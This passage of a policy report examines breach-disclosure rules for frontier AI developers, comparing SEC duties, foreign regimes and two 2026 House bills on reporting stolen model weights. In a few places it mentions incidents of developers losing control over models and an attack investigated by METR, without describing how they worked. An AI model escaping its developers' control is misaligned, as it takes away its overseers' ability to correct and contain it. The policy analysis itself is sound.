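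The listing date also affects how long a company can be listed before it must describe its cybersecurity under Item 106. If OpenAI went public in May 2027, its prospectus would contain its 2026 accounts, so its first annual report would cover 2027 and be due at the end of March 2028. OpenAI could therefore be listed for ten months before it had to provide the description. For Anthropic, which listed in November, the gap is about four months.

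### Developers still outside the SEC's rules

Several leading developers owe the SEC nothing when somebody steals their models, and most of them are outside the United States.

| Developer | Position in December 2026 | SEC incident duties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (United States) | Private | None |
| Mistral (France) | Private | None |
| DeepSeek and ByteDance (China) | Private | None |
| Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax (China) | Listed in Hong Kong only | None |
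| Alibaba and Baidu (China) | Listed in Hong Kong and New York | Limited duties as foreign private issuers |

Hong Kong requires listed companies to publish price-sensitive information as soon as reasonably practicable, so MiniMax might have to announce the theft of a model if the news would affect its share price. China's internet regulator requires companies to report serious network incidents within hours, but those reports are not public. Mistral has to report to the EU's AI Office, also in confidence.

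Alibaba and Baidu must describe their cybersecurity to the SEC every year, but whether they must report an individual incident depends largely on Hong Kong's rules. Both have also released the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, so an attacker would have no reason to steal those weights.

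## Whether AI developers should have to disclose breaches publicly

If someone copied OpenAI's model weights, the company could keep the theft from the American public. Anthropic would have to announce a material theft because its shares are now publicly listed. Whether the law should treat the two companies alike depends on what a report is supposed to achieve. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that governments have mostly failed to ask that question.

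By the federal government's count, 22 agencies collect incident reports through 13 forms and 10 websites, and only three of the agencies accept another agency's form. Jason Healey, a cyber-policy scholar at Columbia University, thinks attempts to harmonise the reporting rules will fail until officials know what they would do with the reports. "What actions and decisions is such information supposed to drive?" he asks. The answer should determine both the deadline and the questions on the form.

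The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* compares a Coast Guard rule with two proposed rules, one for pipelines and railways and CISA's for critical infrastructure. All three are meant to reduce cyber risk, but they define a reportable incident differently and set different deadlines, and reports under the Coast Guard rule go to a different office.

DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023), a paper from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, separates the older laws by purpose. State breach laws help consumers prevent identity theft, most federal rules help regulators manage risk, and the SEC's rules inform investors. For AI developers, disclosure could also let outsiders judge whether a company can guard a dangerous model.

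| Purpose | What the reader needs to know | How soon | Must it be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people protect their own data | Which of their records leaked | Days or weeks | No, a letter is enough |
| Let investors value the company | The likely effect on the business | Before much trading takes place | Yes |
| Help officials find the thief and warn other targets | Technical traces and the suspected attacker | Hours or days | Usually not |
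| Let outsiders judge the company's security | What failed and what the company changed | Months | Yes |

One report can't do all of this well. A Form 8-K is filed too late to help officials chase an intruder, but before the company can explain what went wrong. People who disagree about disclosure by AI developers are often thinking of different rows of this table.

### Who wants what

Advocacy groups and a few senators have pressed hardest for public disclosure by all frontier developers, including those that aren't publicly traded. In September, a coalition wrote to the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own security commitments (ARI 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the letter, whose signatories include Common Cause, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute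 and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

The coalition asked for binding federal standards and mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models. It complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, but it did not specifically ask for a public notice after every serious breach.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, came closer to asking for a public disclosure requirement. He sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and wrote that "the American people deserve to know the details" of that incident and others like it, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But he was asking about particular incidents that had already become known. Nobody has yet written a detailed bill to require public disclosure.

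The members of Congress who have written bills on stolen weights prefer that developers report to the government confidentially. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants officials to have "the information needed to act quickly", as quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His office complains in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed a broader law that also relies on confidential reports.

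In September, OpenAI, which had already asked California to strengthen SB 53, began lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. None of the four parts of its published plan was a requirement to disclose breaches publicly.

The White House favours voluntary arrangements. In August it showed a few technology companies an outline of a voluntary AI security framework. It had not published the details by 10 September, although more than two dozen advocates had asked for them and the non-profit Protect Democracy had gone to court, so outsiders couldn't tell what, if anything, the companies were expected to share about breaches. Some in the industry also dislike mandatory reporting. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "data-sharing requirements" in an early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill.

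Voluntary sharing, which leaves the victim to decide whether to report a breach, has a weak record. Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, worries that companies tell the bureau too little (Starks, 2026, *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*). He thinks they misunderstand how the bureau uses the information, which he says helps victims as well as investigators. An FBI official has an interest in receiving more reports, but OpenAI's decision not to tell the FBI about the 2023 forum intrusion supports his complaint.

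### The bills in Congress

Two 2026 U.S. House bills, Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* and Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act*, would require developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 25 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those the Commerce Department designates | Those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
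| When weights count | Unauthorised access, theft, or an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration |
| Who receives the report | Secretary of Commerce, who informs congressional leaders | A new under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Deadline | 7 days from knowing or reasonably believing that it happened | 72 hours from having the facts for a reasonable belief |
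| What gets published | Nothing | No individual reports; Congress gets an anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State laws on AI incidents | Left in force | Overridden |

If an engineer notices the theft on 20 March, the FRONTIER Act would require a report by 23 March and Moran's bill would require one by 27 March. SB 53 would not require a report until someone died or was injured.

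Moran's bill also covers near misses. A developer would have to report a serious incident that was reasonably likely to happen and that only luck prevented, such as an intruder reaching the weights and then losing the connection. If a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs.

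In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use one to regulate or punish that developer, except for breaking the reporting law itself. California could still sue over an incident using evidence it had found independently, and officials could act on a report to reduce a danger to the public.

The FRONTIER Act has no such ban. It uses SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of them, theft of model weights and loss of control over a model. OpenAI would therefore very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. An earlier draft gave developers 15 days to report, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Unlike Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act does not explicitly exempt incident reports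 from freedom of information requests, but the existing exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably cover most of what they contain.

Neither bill adequately covers research secrets. Both define weights as the contents of a trained model, so a developer would not have to report the theft of an unpublished training method. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google and the intrusion into OpenAI's forum would have fallen outside the bills' categories, though Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department add new categories.

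The FRONTIER Act's most contentious clause would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning incident reports, independent audits or transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Supporters want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, but the July bill sets no end date.

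Under the proposed federal law, officials would learn of stolen model weights within days, whereas under the state laws they might never hear of the theft. But the federal law would also prevent states from trying stricter rules. New York's new AI office, for example, could no longer require developers to publish information after an incident. The ARI coalition wants Congress to set a minimum and let states go further.

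General laws would still apply, so a developer that lost its payroll files would have to notify its staff. A state could also argue that a law requiring public notice of stolen weights falls under neither the part on incidents, which covers reports to governments, nor the part on transparency, which covers what developers disclose about their models and risk management, though a court might well disagree.

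In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would have given developers a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

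Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could use that power to learn about a past theft, but only by knowing to ask. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

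The House bills have not got much further. Both went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the FRONTIER Act also went to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as his bill's only sponsor, while the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. In late November, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) blamed the lack of progress on rivalry between committees. It also reported that Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline with an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department.

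Moran gained some allies on 19 November, when he and two Democrats launched a House caucus on AI safety with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Investors and everyone else

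Critics of relying on the SEC's rules point out that the rules protect shareholders, while the people most at risk from a stolen model may own no shares. If Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI each had an equally capable model stolen, the public would face the same danger from each theft. But the theft could be material at Anthropic and immaterial at Alphabet, and the rules would not apply to OpenAI.

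The SEC could fairly reply that Congress created it to protect investors, and that other agencies should deal with dangerous technology. The Atlantic Council argued in 2023 that public filings with the SEC would also benefit the "broader cybersecurity ecosystem" in a way that confidential reports to CISA would not. In practice the benefit has been modest, because companies' first reports under Item 1.05 have seldom described what the intruder took.

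The value of public disclosure also depends on what people could do with the news. Someone who learns that a thief has her bank details can call the bank, but she can do little about the theft of a frontier model. A hospital or software company, however, could make security repairs sooner, which would be worth doing if the stolen model was as good at finding flaws as Claude Mythos.

Officials might be able to warn such organisations privately if only a few were at risk. But if a model could attack almost anyone, an effective warning would have to reach a very large number of them. CISA's proposed reporting rule alone would cover hundreds of thousands of organisations, and a warning sent to that many would soon become public.

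This supports a duty to warn that depends on what the stolen model can do, rather than on the developer's ownership or share price. The argument is weaker for less capable models, since a confidential report might give officials everything they need.

### What an attacker learns

A foreign intelligence service can learn from a public notice that its victim has detected the intrusion, and roughly when. The spies may then destroy evidence or switch to a route the company hasn't found. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while, and an early announcement would end that.

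F5's delayed announcement shows that secrecy can be useful, since the company had fixes ready for its customers when it disclosed the breach. This supports delaying disclosure, which the SEC's rules already allow on national security grounds, but not keeping a theft secret permanently.

Attackers often learn that they have been detected even without public disclosure. By the time Microsoft filed its first report in January 2024, it had already shut the Russian hackers out of its executives' mailboxes, and they would have noticed losing access. Business groups that oppose the SEC's deadline argue that disclosure also helps criminals, but there is little evidence for this so far.

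Keeping a breach secret also protects less once a thief has the weights. Customers of Microsoft and F5 could not undo a theft, but they could change passwords or install fixes. A developer cannot change a copy that somebody else is running. Secrecy may still help investigators find the thief before the copy spreads, which could matter a great deal in the first weeks and much less after a year.

Confidential reports carry their own security risk. The Commerce Department would hold detailed accounts of how intruders got into the country's leading AI companies, and a foreign intelligence service would want to read them. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that they had copied any. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to staff who need to know, and Moran's bill would give the department 180 days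 to write protective procedures. A two-paragraph public notice would be far less useful to a spy than a leaked report with technical details.

### Checking what the labs claim

AI developers publish descriptions of how they protect their models, but outsiders have little evidence to check those descriptions against. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum stayed secret for more than a year, and the Commission has not released OpenAI's report on the German wiki. Under either House bill, officials might know that a company had lost its model weights twice while customers and researchers who read its security framework did not.

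The problem predates AI. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (2021), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, found that "independent, thoughtful and reliable investigations are rare in cybersecurity". It also noted that good data on past incidents can disappear as web links stop working. The report attributed a "culture of secrecy" to companies' fear of liability.

Supporters of confidential reporting can cite the same finding. If companies hide incidents because they fear lawsuits, they should be franker in a protected report than in a public one, and Moran's bill offers a lot of protection. That is plausible, but confidentiality alone may not be enough. Leatherman's complaint suggests that companies also withhold information from the FBI, which does not normally publish what victims tell it. The case for confidentiality is stronger when reporting is compulsory.

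Independent auditors could also do some of the checking. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted report. Under SB 813, a law California passed in September, a state agency will designate organisations to assess the risks of frontier models. An auditor examining a developer's security might well find a theft. As in Illinois, the developer could redact the details, but the federal bill would require it to justify each redaction and send officials the full text.

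A developer's public notice wouldn't guarantee an accurate account either, because the company writes it. Microsoft's early assurance about its source code, for example, was soon out of date. Outsiders can check a company's account only if someone else has examined the evidence.

Aviation's disclosure rules avoid some of the conflict between candour and publicity. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings, and the law bars people from using the report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the nearest equivalent in AI, but METR has no power to demand records and depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

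An investigator must also know that a breach has happened, and the theft of a file is easier to hide than a plane crash because a copied file leaves the original in place. Requiring developers to report breaches confidentially would solve that problem, and an independent body could publish its findings once an active intruder was no longer a danger. Both House bills provide for the confidential report, but neither requires anyone to investigate the theft and publish the results.
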